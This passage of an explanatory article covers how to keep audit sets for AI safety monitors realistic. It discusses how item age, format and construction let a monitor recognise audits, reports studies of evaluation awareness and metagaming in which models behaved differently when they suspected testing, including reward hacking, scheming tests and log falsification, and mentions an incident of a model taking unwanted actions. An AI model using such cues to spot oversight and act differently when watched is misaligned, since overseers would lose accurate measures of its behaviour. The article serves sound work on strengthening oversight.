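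A probe for age would need the same precaution. If all the old training examples were short chats and all the new ones were agent sessions, the probe would learn to recognise agent sessions instead of age. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes worked much better when the model received prompts in its developer's default template, so an owner should give the monitor audit items in the same template it uses in production.

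### Whether old chats pass as real

These studies show that models recognise tests, and that an item's format strongly affects whether they do. The studies weren't designed to measure how models judge old but real conversations, so they can't show whether age also makes an item look like a test.

OpenAI's test used production conversations with GPT-5.2 from between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. The simulated deployments started from the same model's traffic, so the two groups were equally old, and comparing them couldn't show an effect of age. The traditional evaluations differed so much in format that the difference would have hidden any effect of age.

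Of the 333 deployment transcripts that Li and colleagues used, 85 came from datasets published in 2024 or earlier. Those 85 included 30 from WildBench, a benchmark that other researchers built from WildChat conversations of 2023 and 2024. Other transcripts in the set were agent sessions that users shared in 2026. Li and colleagues grouped the transcripts by the model that wrote the responses and by whether they were chats or agent sessions, not by age. They have published the dataset, so someone could still compare the old transcripts with the new ones.

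At least three studies have used WildChat, but none gives a clear answer. Williams and colleagues graded new replies to WildChat conversations for misbehaviour, as did Sheahan and Carroll, but neither study reported whether the conversations looked like tests. Singh and Chaudhary mixed 100 WildChat prompts with 100 school mathematics problems, but they analysed the models' reasons for their verdicts.

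The closest evidence comes from Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built probes for six open models from pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They then used the probes to compare WildChat prompts with questions from MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer of each model, the AUC was above 0.7, meaning the probe rated a randomly chosen WildChat prompt as more like real use than a randomly chosen MASK question more than 70% of the time.

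Prompts at least about two years old therefore still looked more real than test questions. This is only weak evidence about age, because the probes ranked old chats against test questions, not against current chats. The AUC was also much lower at some other layers, and below chance at several. The prompts came without their original replies, so nothing in them showed the style of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

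Reading the models' outputs would have revealed little of this. When Heidari and colleagues had the six models answer MASK questions, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's scores were at most weakly related to the signs that did appear. So an owner who finds no mention of a test in a monitor's written reasoning can't conclude that the audit items look real to the monitor.

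A simple, more direct experiment would be to give a current model complete WildChat conversations, including the original replies, and ask it the same question that GPT-5.2 answered about its own traffic. If the model labeled about 5% of them as evaluations, as GPT-5.2 did with recent conversations, this would show that age alone need not make a conversation look like a test. A much higher rate would be harder to interpret, because WildChat also contains many automated prompts and bare greetings. One version of the experiment should include today's date in the model's instructions, since an old date may look odd only next to a current one.

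Even a low rate wouldn't mean that old items are safe in every audit. A monitor can classify a January transcript as a real conversation and still detect that it is eleven months old. If it had learned in training that the company's audit items tend to be old, it could use the age to identify them, however real they looked. Without that training, it would probably be less likely to classify an old item copied from real traffic as a test than a new item written in the style of an exam.

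## From recognising an old item to changing a verdict

A monitor that can tell how old an item is won't necessarily judge it differently. For an old date to distort the audit score, the monitor has to receive the date, recognise that it is old, infer that someone is testing it, and then reach a different verdict than it would in ordinary work. If any of these steps fails, the date doesn't distort the score in this way, although the audit set may still measure the wrong thing.

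The steps multiply, so the overall effect can be small. Take some invented figures for the company's 1,000 forbidden audit items. All of them contain an old date, the monitor notices it in half of them, and it infers a test in a fifth of those. If the monitor catches ten percentage points more of the items it believes to be tests, the audit overstates its catch rate by

1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 percentage point

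With a catch rate near 90%, a score based on 1,000 items has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the company wouldn't detect the difference.

The engineer can test each step separately, starting by counting the items that contain an old date. To check whether the monitor notices the date, the engineer can ask it in a separate call whether anything in the transcript is out of date. The direct question described earlier tests the inference. To test the effect on the verdict, the engineer can tell the monitor that an item is an audit item and compare its verdicts on the same items with and without that notice. If the notice doesn't change the verdicts, an old date probably has little effect on them either, though the monitor might disbelieve the notice.

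### How much an old date gives away

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a sign should count as evidence of an audit:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an input is an audit item before anyone looks at it. If one in every 1,000 inputs is an audit item, the prior odds are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio for a sign, such as an old date, is the share of audit items that have it divided by the share of real inputs that have it. If all audit items and 2% of real inputs contain an old date, the ratio is 100/2 = 50.

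The posterior odds are then 50 to 999, a probability of about 4.8%. Counting inputs gives the same answer. Among 1,000 inputs, one audit item and about 20 real inputs have an old date, so about 1 in 21 inputs with an old date is an audit item.

Further signs raise the probability quickly if they are independent:

| Signs present | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of an audit item |
|---|---|---|
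| None considered | 1 | 0.1% |
| Old date | 50 | 4.8% |
| Old date, old model's style | 50 × 8 = 400 | 29% |
| Old date, old style, outdated task type | 50 × 8 × 3 = 1,200 | 55% |

But these signs aren't independent, because they all reflect the item's age. Suppose the old style appears in 80% of audit items and 10% of real inputs, which gives the ratio of 8. Real inputs with an old date are often old files, so perhaps half of them also contain the old model's writing. After accounting for the date, the ratio for style is only 80/50 = 1.6. If the ratio for task type falls from 3 to 1.2 for the same reason, the combined ratio is 96 and the probability is about 9%, not 55%.

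An old date is also weaker evidence that an input comes from the audit set if real inputs often contain old dates. At a company whose agents mostly maintain old software, 10% of real inputs might contain one. The date's ratio would then fall to 10, and the probability to about 1%.

A monitor should reach these probabilities if it has the true rate of audit items, one input in 1,000. A real monitor doesn't have this figure and may start from a much higher estimate. GPT-5.2, for instance, mistook about 5% of real conversations for evaluations. A monitor that started from 5% would reach 72% after seeing the old date. Most of the inputs it suspected would be real work, but its audit score would still be distorted, because it would suspect every audit item and only 2% of the real work.

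### How awareness affects assistants

The evidence that models act on such suspicions comes from AI assistants. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes experiments in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) in which removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased its covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI study metagaming, a broader habit that they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story the task presents. A model that obeys an instruction because someone might inspect its tool calls is metagaming, even if it has no opinion on whether the task is a test. A grader could likewise consider who might check its verdict without deciding whether the item is real.

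During part of the capabilities training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test samples containing a statement that the model was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and capabilities. Earlier work by Schoen and others found that the released o3's statements about being tested causally influenced how often it misbehaved.

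Metagaming doesn't reliably make a model behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it alongside good and bad behaviour, and in many of their tests misbehaviour stayed frequent or increased as metagaming rose. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, later training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for better reasons or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

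Williams and colleagues used a monitor to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The monitor read the model's reasoning and actions. The average score was 50.5 in tests for scheming, 72.7 in tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and 0.05 in simulated deployments.

Most of that gap seems to come from how often metagaming occurs. The averages include conversations without any, and metagaming appeared in 62% of the scheming samples and 76% of the reward-hacking samples, but in 0.076% of the simulated deployments. If conversations without metagaming scored zero, the average influence in the rest was about 82 for the scheming samples, 96 for the reward-hacking samples and 66 for the simulated deployments. These scores are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, so they don't show what GPT-5.2 would have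 done without metagaming.

Making a test more realistic doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Anthropic gave its automated tester real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% but didn't significantly change the rate of reward hacking. The models' behaviour may not have depended on whether a test looked artificial, or the improved tests may still have looked too artificial.

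### Context and graders' verdicts

No published experiment seems to test whether graders judge differently because they recognise their own audit. Existing experiments measure sensitivity to context by changing something around an item and checking whether the verdict changes.

Of these experiments, the one most relevant to age used false dates. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. One answer in each pair was labelled as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Neither judge mentioned the dates in its explanations.

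*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges. On pairs of short stories, swapping the labels shifted the choices by between 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B referred to the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so recognising the date evidently didn't prevent it from affecting their choices.

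A date can therefore affect a verdict because the judge prefers newer work, even if the judge doesn't infer that it is being tested. Such a preference would affect old files in real traffic as well as old audit items. The size of these shifts is a poor guide to the effect on an audit item from January, because the labels were explicit and 75 years apart, and the judges were comparing two answers instead of applying a rule to one.

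The experiment by Gupta and colleagues came closer to an audit, since one of its prompts described the evaluation as a "critical safety audit". But both the audit and the stakes concerned the model under evaluation, not the judges. Gupta and colleagues had expected the judges to be stricter when the prompt said that high scores would lead to wider deployment, but the judges were lenient on average even then.

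The pattern was also less uniform than the averages suggest. Across the 72 combinations of judge, prompt and response type in the two safety benchmarks, the share of responses labelled unsafe fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. It fell most for subtly harmful responses that were hard to classify. An audit set of obvious cases could therefore miss most of such an effect.

Judges can also react to the same context in opposite ways. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate identical answers with and without the views of six other people. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and the sixth judge's ratings changed little. A finding about one company's monitor may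 therefore not apply to another company's, or even to the same company's next monitor.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) added irrelevant information to requests, and for most safety judges the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, hardly changed. But the F1 score can stay stable while individual verdicts switch in both directions, as Zahran and colleagues found when they changed only the stated date. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models applied rules to cases in areas such as lending and medical triage, and narrative details irrelevant to the rules barely affected their decisions. A monitor with a precise rubric may be similarly hard to sway, though those models weren't judging the work of other AI systems.

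### Whether a grader needs a motive

An assistant under test may gain something, such as deployment, by behaving differently. A grader that labels transcripts has no obvious stake in its own audit, so it would have no reason to treat an audit item differently even if it recognised one. Some evidence from assistants supports this objection. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told a model that a high score would block its deployment, and the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated over the course of training. This increase didn't occur in a version where a low score would block deployment, which gave the model no reason to underperform.

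But a grader could learn to be careful with test-like inputs without wanting anything. Its training examples need known verdicts, so many of them probably come from constructed sets, where careful checking earns a better score. If the grader also trains on ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless, it can score well there by approving quickly. This training could teach it to look harder at anything that resembles a test item, as it learns any other association. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming may be useful for earning reward in general. If so, training could favour it in graders too.

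Gupta and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the judges became more lenient whether the stated consequence was a reward or a punishment. The researchers suspect that training had taught the judges to avoid conflict in any high-stakes evaluation, but they didn't test this.

A habit learned in this way would depend on whatever the training examples had in common, which might not include age. The monitor could also do well on old items simply because its training examples date from the same months as the audit set. January's items would then resemble those examples, and the monitor may judge them more accurately than December's work without recognising them as old.

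### A test that crosses age with origin

To find out whether an item's age affects verdicts, the company needs to vary age separately from other signs of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a similar approach for assistants. The UK's AI Security Institute collected its staff's Claude Code sessions to distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment.

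For a monitor, the two factors would be age and origin. The engineer would collect four groups: real and constructed items from January, and real and constructed items from December. Each group needs both harmless and forbidden actions. The monitor would judge all of them in December, through the same software as live traffic and with the same stated date.

The groups must be equally difficult. Several reviewers can label every item with its group and date hidden. The engineer can then select items so that each group has the same mix of tasks and the same rate of disagreement among reviewers. This won't fully match the difficulty for a model, which may be more accurate about January's products than December's, so the engineer should leave out items whose verdict depends on recent facts but keep borderline items. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent wordings of a judge's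 instructions, the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases, and the judges became less consistent mainly on questions that were already borderline.

All four groups also need the same surrounding information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that a judge's earlier score can stay in its context, for example as a tag on a revised answer. If real inputs carry such tags and constructed ones don't, the effect of the tags could be mistaken for an effect of origin. The monitor should also judge each item several times to show how often its verdicts change by chance. The judges do this in *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests 25 judges on reworded requests.

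The results for forbidden actions might look like these invented catch rates:

| Origin | January items | December items |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 84% | 84% |
| Constructed | 91% | 87% |

Here, age makes no difference to the catch rate on real items but adds four points on constructed ones. If the groups are equally difficult, this suggests that the monitor reacts to age only in combination with other signs of construction. New constructed items would still overstate the catch rate by three points, while old real items wouldn't overstate it. If old real items had also scored higher, the cause could be recognition, familiarity or a reaction to old material in general. Telling the monitor explicitly that an item is part of an audit would help to separate these causes, because if its verdicts don't change, it is unlikely to be acting on recognition.

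The engineer should also compare false alarms on the harmless items. A monitor that becomes stricter when it suspects a test will catch more forbidden actions but also block more harmless ones. If it instead becomes more careful, it will catch more forbidden actions and block fewer harmless ones, so both error rates will look lower in the audit than they are in production.

The main obstacle is the number of items needed. With 500 forbidden items in each group, the four-point difference between the two age effects would have a 95% margin of error of about six points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 4,500 items per group, but the company has caught only a few dozen real forbidden actions.

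A smaller experiment can test the effect of dates alone. The engineer gives the monitor the same January items twice, once with a stated date in January and once with one in December, so the difficulty is identical. If 30 of 1,000 forbidden items switch from missed to caught and 10 switch the other way, the catch rate rises by two points, with a margin of error of about 1.2. Since a new stated date can change answers by itself, the engineer should also change the date on items that contain no trace of when they took place, and subtract any shift in their catch rate. This experiment can't measure the effect of obsolete commands or an old model's style, because they stay the same in both runs.

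## Rebuilding audit items from recent traffic

If an audit set looks old, its owner can edit the surface details of its items, have a current model write new responses, or draw new items from current traffic. The repairs that remove more signs of age also need more labelling.

| Repair | What it renews | What stays old | The known verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing surface details | Dates, names, version numbers | The response, the tool formats, the task mix | Usually still holds |
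| Regenerating the response | The last response and its tool calls | The request, the earlier turns, the task mix | No longer holds |
| Drawing new items | Everything | Nothing at first | Reviewers have to establish it |

Editing can also create contradictions, as when the January item about the Winter Olympics moved to December.

Regenerating the response is called prefix resampling, and it is most useful just before a change of model. The company in the running example switches its agents to a new model on 1 July, so in June it has no traffic from that model. Its engineers could have the new model write the next response in each of June's sessions, so that audit items are ready on the first day. Once the new model has been in service for a few weeks, copying its real responses is simpler.

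### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

The best-documented form of prefix resampling is the deployment simulation that Williams and colleagues built at OpenAI. Its purpose is to predict how often a new assistant will misbehave after release, not to audit graders. It has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
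2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Run graders built on GPT-5 Thinking over the responses to look for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses flagged for each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

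The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release. It revised them after release, once it had improved the simulation but before anyone had looked at the real rates. It made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The mean error was a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, whose forecasts were least accurate for agentic failures. Sheahan and Carroll reported a somewhat larger error for WildChat, but they included more models.

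For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. It helped more where behaviour had changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Old conversations and unrealistic environments

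A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new model's traffic, or because the test environment differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own production conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between these results and the real rates had to come from the test environment. They measured the effect of using older conversations by comparing the same results with GPT-5.4's responses in GPT-5.2's conversations.

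The environment caused most of the largest errors. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use web search as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated responses with different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since corrected.

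An owner who regenerates responses should therefore use the same software, instructions and tool definitions as in production. Conversations a few months old may then be good enough to start from. The test provides little evidence about older ones, because GPT-5.2's conversations were only about six weeks to three and a half months older than GPT-5.4's. It also compared rates of misbehaviour, and two sets of items can have the same rates and still look different.

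Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage and even out seasonal changes, but later suspected that the most recent traffic would have been better. When they tracked the rates week by week, the typical category's rate varied more during one model's time in service than between models. The categories that varied most changed more between models.

This evidence for using a recent window is tentative. OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other changes while each model was in service, so some of the weekly variation may have come from the product rather than its users. The team also left out GPT-5.4 because its data didn't cover a comparable part of that model's time in service. The source of the variation matters less for a grader audit, though. If the company changes its agents' instructions in November, sessions from December will reflect the change whatever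 the users do. The main risk of a short window is that it covers an unusual fortnight, such as the days before a tax deadline.

### New labels for new responses

A deployment simulation uses graders to measure the assistant, while a grader audit tests the graders themselves. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so their forecasts could have looked just as accurate even if the graders had missed half of all violations both times. Accurate forecasts therefore don't show that the graders' verdicts were correct, and an owner can't use those verdicts as the answer key for an audit.

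The old label doesn't carry over to a regenerated response either. Suppose that in a January item, a user asks for a tidier repository and an agent deletes a shared branch without permission. The new model might ask the user first, which would change the item from forbidden to harmless. If the engineer kept the old label, a monitor that correctly passed the new item would be marked wrong.

Reviewers should label each new response without knowing the old label or the monitor's verdict. When they disagree, they should settle the case if they can, because dropping every disputed item would leave only easy ones. The engineer also shouldn't save time by assuming that everything the monitor passed is harmless, because the audit could then never reveal a harmful response that the monitor missed.

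Reviewers can create new audit items by labelling a random sample of recent inputs that the monitor has already judged. The monitor can't have identified these as audit items, because they were ordinary inputs when it judged them. This method works well for measuring false alarms but poorly for measuring misses, because a random sample of 1,000 inputs will often contain no violations.

In a conversation with 13 rounds, regenerating only the last response leaves 12 of the assistant's replies in the old model's style. Replacing those is difficult because each user message reacts to the reply before it, so another model would have to write new user messages. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were estimating rates and did not check whether the style made the items recognizable as audit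 items.

This is easier with coding agents. The median Claude Code session has a single human prompt, so a current agent can redo the whole session from that prompt and leave none of the old model's replies in it, though the tools then become the difficult part.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and those results depend on files, servers and services that have changed since the original session. Giving the new model access to the live systems could cause the very damage that the monitor is there to catch. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 play the part of the tools and make up their results. They gave it four aids:

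- **The original session.** If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, it can get the same result, including any error.
- **The code as it was.** A container holds the repository at the right commit, with any files that the user hadn't yet committed. Commands that need no network can run there and return real results.
- **Recorded tool results.** A searchable database of calls and responses from other sessions shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
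- **Read-only access to network services.** GPT-5.4 can look up what a request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.5 continued sessions that originally involved GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also served as the discriminator in the test described earlier, where its task was to pick the real ending. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Each aid also seemed to help on its own.

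The discriminator ended up doing no better than chance, even though different models had written the two endings. But GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the result, and another model might detect differences that it missed. The team had also tuned the simulator and discriminator prompts alternately over eight rounds. A classifier trained on labelled examples would be a harder test.

These aids make a session realistic for its own date, which isn't always what an audit needs. If an engineer restores January's code and fills the database with January's tool results, the regenerated session will resemble January's traffic. To get a December item, the engineer should start from a December session or at least use December's tool definitions and records. How much this matters depends on what the monitor receives. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't read tool outputs, so simulated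 results can affect it only through the commands the agent runs next.

### Inventing a session from scratch

An owner without recorded sessions can have a model invent the whole environment. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make these invented environments more convincing. They worked with Petri, which tests assistants by having an "auditor" model make up a scenario and play both the user and the tools.

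The first technique, critique refinement, applies to each of the auditor's moves. A copy of the model under test criticises the auditor's draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks more like real use. The second technique, DISH, runs the model under test inside a real coding program such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine.

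To measure realism, the team showed the model under test an invented transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the invented one half the time. These were the results for critique refinement on 149 scenarios, and for DISH on 12 coding scenarios and 12 rewordings of them:

| Model under test | Critique refinement, before and after | DISH, before and after |
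|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

In the coding scenarios, combining the two techniques worked better than either alone for every model, though GPT-5.5 still picked the invented transcript only 9% of the time. With so few scenarios, DISH's improvement was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

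Many of Petri's scenarios are dramatic, which could reveal that they are tests however realistic the environment is. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also had the auditor re-create 50 real Claude Code sessions from only the first user message of each, and compared the re-creations with the originals. The share of re-creations judged more realistic than the original rose by 11 to 26 percentage points with critique refinement, and by 6 to 16 points on three of the four models with DISH. Neither technique raised the share above 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and combining them didn't reliably help.

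OpenAI's simulated endings did much better. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different models and tasks, but OpenAI's simulator started with the real code and the original tool results. An owner who has these records should probably use them.

The study also offers indirect evidence about how an item's age affects its realism. Half of the real transcripts in the main comparisons were WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which were more than two years old. Opus 4.8 originally judged the transcript newly invented by a model to be more realistic in only 2% of all pairs, and therefore in at most about 4% of the pairs with a WildChat conversation. Opus 4.8 may have seen WildChat in training, but the result suggests that an old item copied from real use can look less like a test than a newly invented one.

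### Too few real violations

Current traffic contains many harmless items but few violations. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI ran its monitor on tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system.

Collecting examples would take a long time even in ChatGPT's much larger traffic. The graders flagged help with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, and unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7. Collecting 500 examples of each would require searching about 3.1 million responses for violent wrongdoing and 13.5 million for self-harm.

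Violations that the monitor found can't show what it misses, so the engineer needs a source that doesn't depend on the monitor's verdicts, such as reports from employees. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond to them. This will tend to find mistakes that users noticed. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating, which could reduce how many sessions people have to read.

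Confirmed incidents are the most valuable positive items because someone has already investigated what happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model took unwanted actions, and turned the incidents into new evaluations. OpenAI also replayed a small set of the original environments with a new monitor in place. It reported, without publishing numbers, that the monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the earlier safeguards had, and it judged the actions the monitor missed to be of low severity.

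OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat the same misaligned action in a replay, so each replay needs its own label. The original transcript can keep its label, but it is still an example of older traffic. If engineers designed the monitor around particular incidents, its success on those incidents is a poor guide to how it handles new ones, so it is better to withhold some incidents from them.

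When incidents run out, the engineer has to construct violations, for example by having a less careful version of the current model answer a current request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created unsafe versions of a model to make harmful outputs more frequent. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, point out that developers usually already have variants with less safety training. Both teams wanted to estimate how often failures occur, not to make audit items. Such a variant may write differently from the released model. Sun and colleagues' classifier, for example, could nearly always tell a finished Qwen2.5 model from its base version.

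### Minimal edits and matched harmless items

Another method is to change as little as possible in a real session. Suppose that in December a user asks for a tidier repository and adds, "You can delete the old release branches", and the agent deletes them. If an engineer removes that sentence, the deletion becomes unauthorised, but the commands, tool results and model's style are still real and current. The engineer has to check that nothing later refers to the removed permission, such as a reply that begins "As you said".

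If every forbidden item contains an edit and every harmless item is untouched, a monitor could score well by detecting the edits. Each forbidden item should therefore be paired with a harmless item that has a similar edit. In the example, the engineer could make a second copy of the session, keep the permission and remove another sentence of similar length. A monitor that flags the first copy and passes the second has probably taken the permission into account.

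The harmless partners also help measure the construction gap. The company has too few real violations to train a classifier to tell them from edited ones, but it has plenty of untouched harmless sessions to compare with the edited harmless ones. If a classifier can easily tell those two groups apart, the editing leaves traces, and the forbidden items probably contain them too.

This test can't show whether the constructed violations are similar in kind to real ones. Williams and colleagues mention that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave, so real violations may be concentrated in sessions where something has gone wrong. An engineer who edits only sessions that ran smoothly would miss those conditions.

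Making an item more realistic can also remove the violation. Ahlqvist and colleagues scored how closely scenarios kept to their intended test, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when the scenarios were made more realistic. In one original scenario, a power station was about to send false emissions figures to a regulator, and GPT-5.5 overrode an order to stand down. In the more realistic version, the station exceeded no limit and nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to stand down, so it had nothing to override. It raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. Reviewers should therefore label a forbidden item only after the last edit.

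### Consent, personal details and retention

Users' choices about their data limit what an owner can copy from real traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and employees, except in the separate Codex experiment. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because of technical limits. Their rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. An audit set built under the same rules would contain no sessions from business customers, although a monitor might have to judge many of them.

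Consent can also limit who may see the items. Ahlqvist and colleagues published their WildChat conversations, because the licence allows it, but not the Claude Code sessions, which research fellows had donated for internal use only. As a result, an outside auditor may only be able to check a grader on older or less typical material.

Masking names with placeholders can make saved items stand out from live traffic. Plausible invented names are less conspicuous, but a name in a coding session may also appear in file paths, email addresses and commit records. Software that changes the name in one place but misses another creates a contradiction, as careless date edits do.

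If the company has to delete its logs after 90 days, by December it will have no January traffic left for comparison, so it should measure the construction gap in January and save the result. If its rules allow, it could also keep summary counts, such as each task type's share of the traffic and how often each command appears. These counts would be enough to detect a change in task mix or an obsolete command, but not to train a new classifier.

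## How often to refresh an audit set

Audit items start to go out of date as soon as they are in use, so the audit set's owner needs a rule for replacing them. The simplest rules are to replace items on fixed dates, after particular events, when a measurement passes a limit, or continuously in small batches. These rules fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them.

### Four refresh rules

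Fixed dates are the easiest to plan. The company in the running example could replace all 2,000 items every three months and book its reviewers in advance. But traffic can change between refreshes. If the company refreshed its set on 1 June and moved its agents to a new model on 1 July, the set would contain only the old model's responses until the next refresh, two months later. In a quarter when traffic changed little, the reviewers would replace items that were still good.

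Refreshing after events avoids both problems if the owner knows about the event. Different events call for different work:

| Event | What the owner should do |
|---|---|
| The agents move to a new model | Replace items whose responses come from the old model |
| The agents get a new tool, or an input format changes | Replace items that show the old version and add items that show the new one |
| The company changes its rules | Check the labels of the affected items |
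| The company installs a new monitor | Run the same items through both monitors, and check whether the new one saw any of them in training |

This rule misses changes that nobody announces, such as a model update under an unchanged name or a slow shift in the task mix. It can also cause unnecessary work, since some releases barely change how a model writes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on an index of their capabilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on that index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that some models led for longer, including GPT-4 for about a year and o1 for a little over three months. A company that always used the leading model would switch about twice every three months. The company in the example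 switched only once during the year, so its own release calendar is a much better guide than the index to when its items go out of date.

Refreshing the set whenever its measured AUC passes a limit can catch unannounced changes. But items with outdated labels look the same as before, as do items that were in the monitor's training data. The measured AUC is also unreliable for forbidden actions, because the company has few real examples of them.

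Refreshing also cannot remove a construction gap. In the earlier example, the January set had an AUC of 0.69 against January traffic, so with a limit of 0.65 it would have needed replacing on its first day.

Continuous replacement spreads the work evenly and limits the age of the oldest item. After a sudden change in traffic, though, most of the set is outdated at once, and the regular batches take months to replace it.

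### Choosing a maximum age

Suppose the company now builds its items from real sessions, so the construction gap is small. An engineer compares items of different ages with current traffic and gets an AUC of 0.55 for items one month old, 0.62 at three months and 0.75 at six months. These values and the limit of 0.65 are invented. If the AUC rises steadily between three and six months, it reaches the limit at about 3.7 months, so three months is a reasonable maximum age.

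The margin for error is small, because with 500 held-out items from each source, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.62 runs from about 0.585 to 0.655. The limit is also a judgment call, since no one knows at what AUC a monitor's verdicts start to change. A stricter limit of 0.60 would reduce the maximum age to about 2.4 months, or two months in practice.

The engineer should measure each age group separately. When one classifier scores every item, the AUC of a mixed set is the average of its groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. If half the items were one month old, with an AUC of 0.55, and half were six months old, with an AUC of 0.75, the whole set would have an AUC of 0.65. It would only just reach the limit, even though the older half's AUC was far above it.

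The maximum age determines the cost. With a maximum of three months and ten minutes of labelling per item, the company needs

2,000 / 3 ≈ 667 new items a month

667 × 10 minutes ≈ 111 hours a month

The three-month schedule would take 111 hours a month, roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. A two-month maximum would require 1,000 items and 167 hours a month. If three reviewers labelled each item independently, the three-month schedule would take 333 hours a month. These figures exclude the time engineers spend constructing forbidden items.

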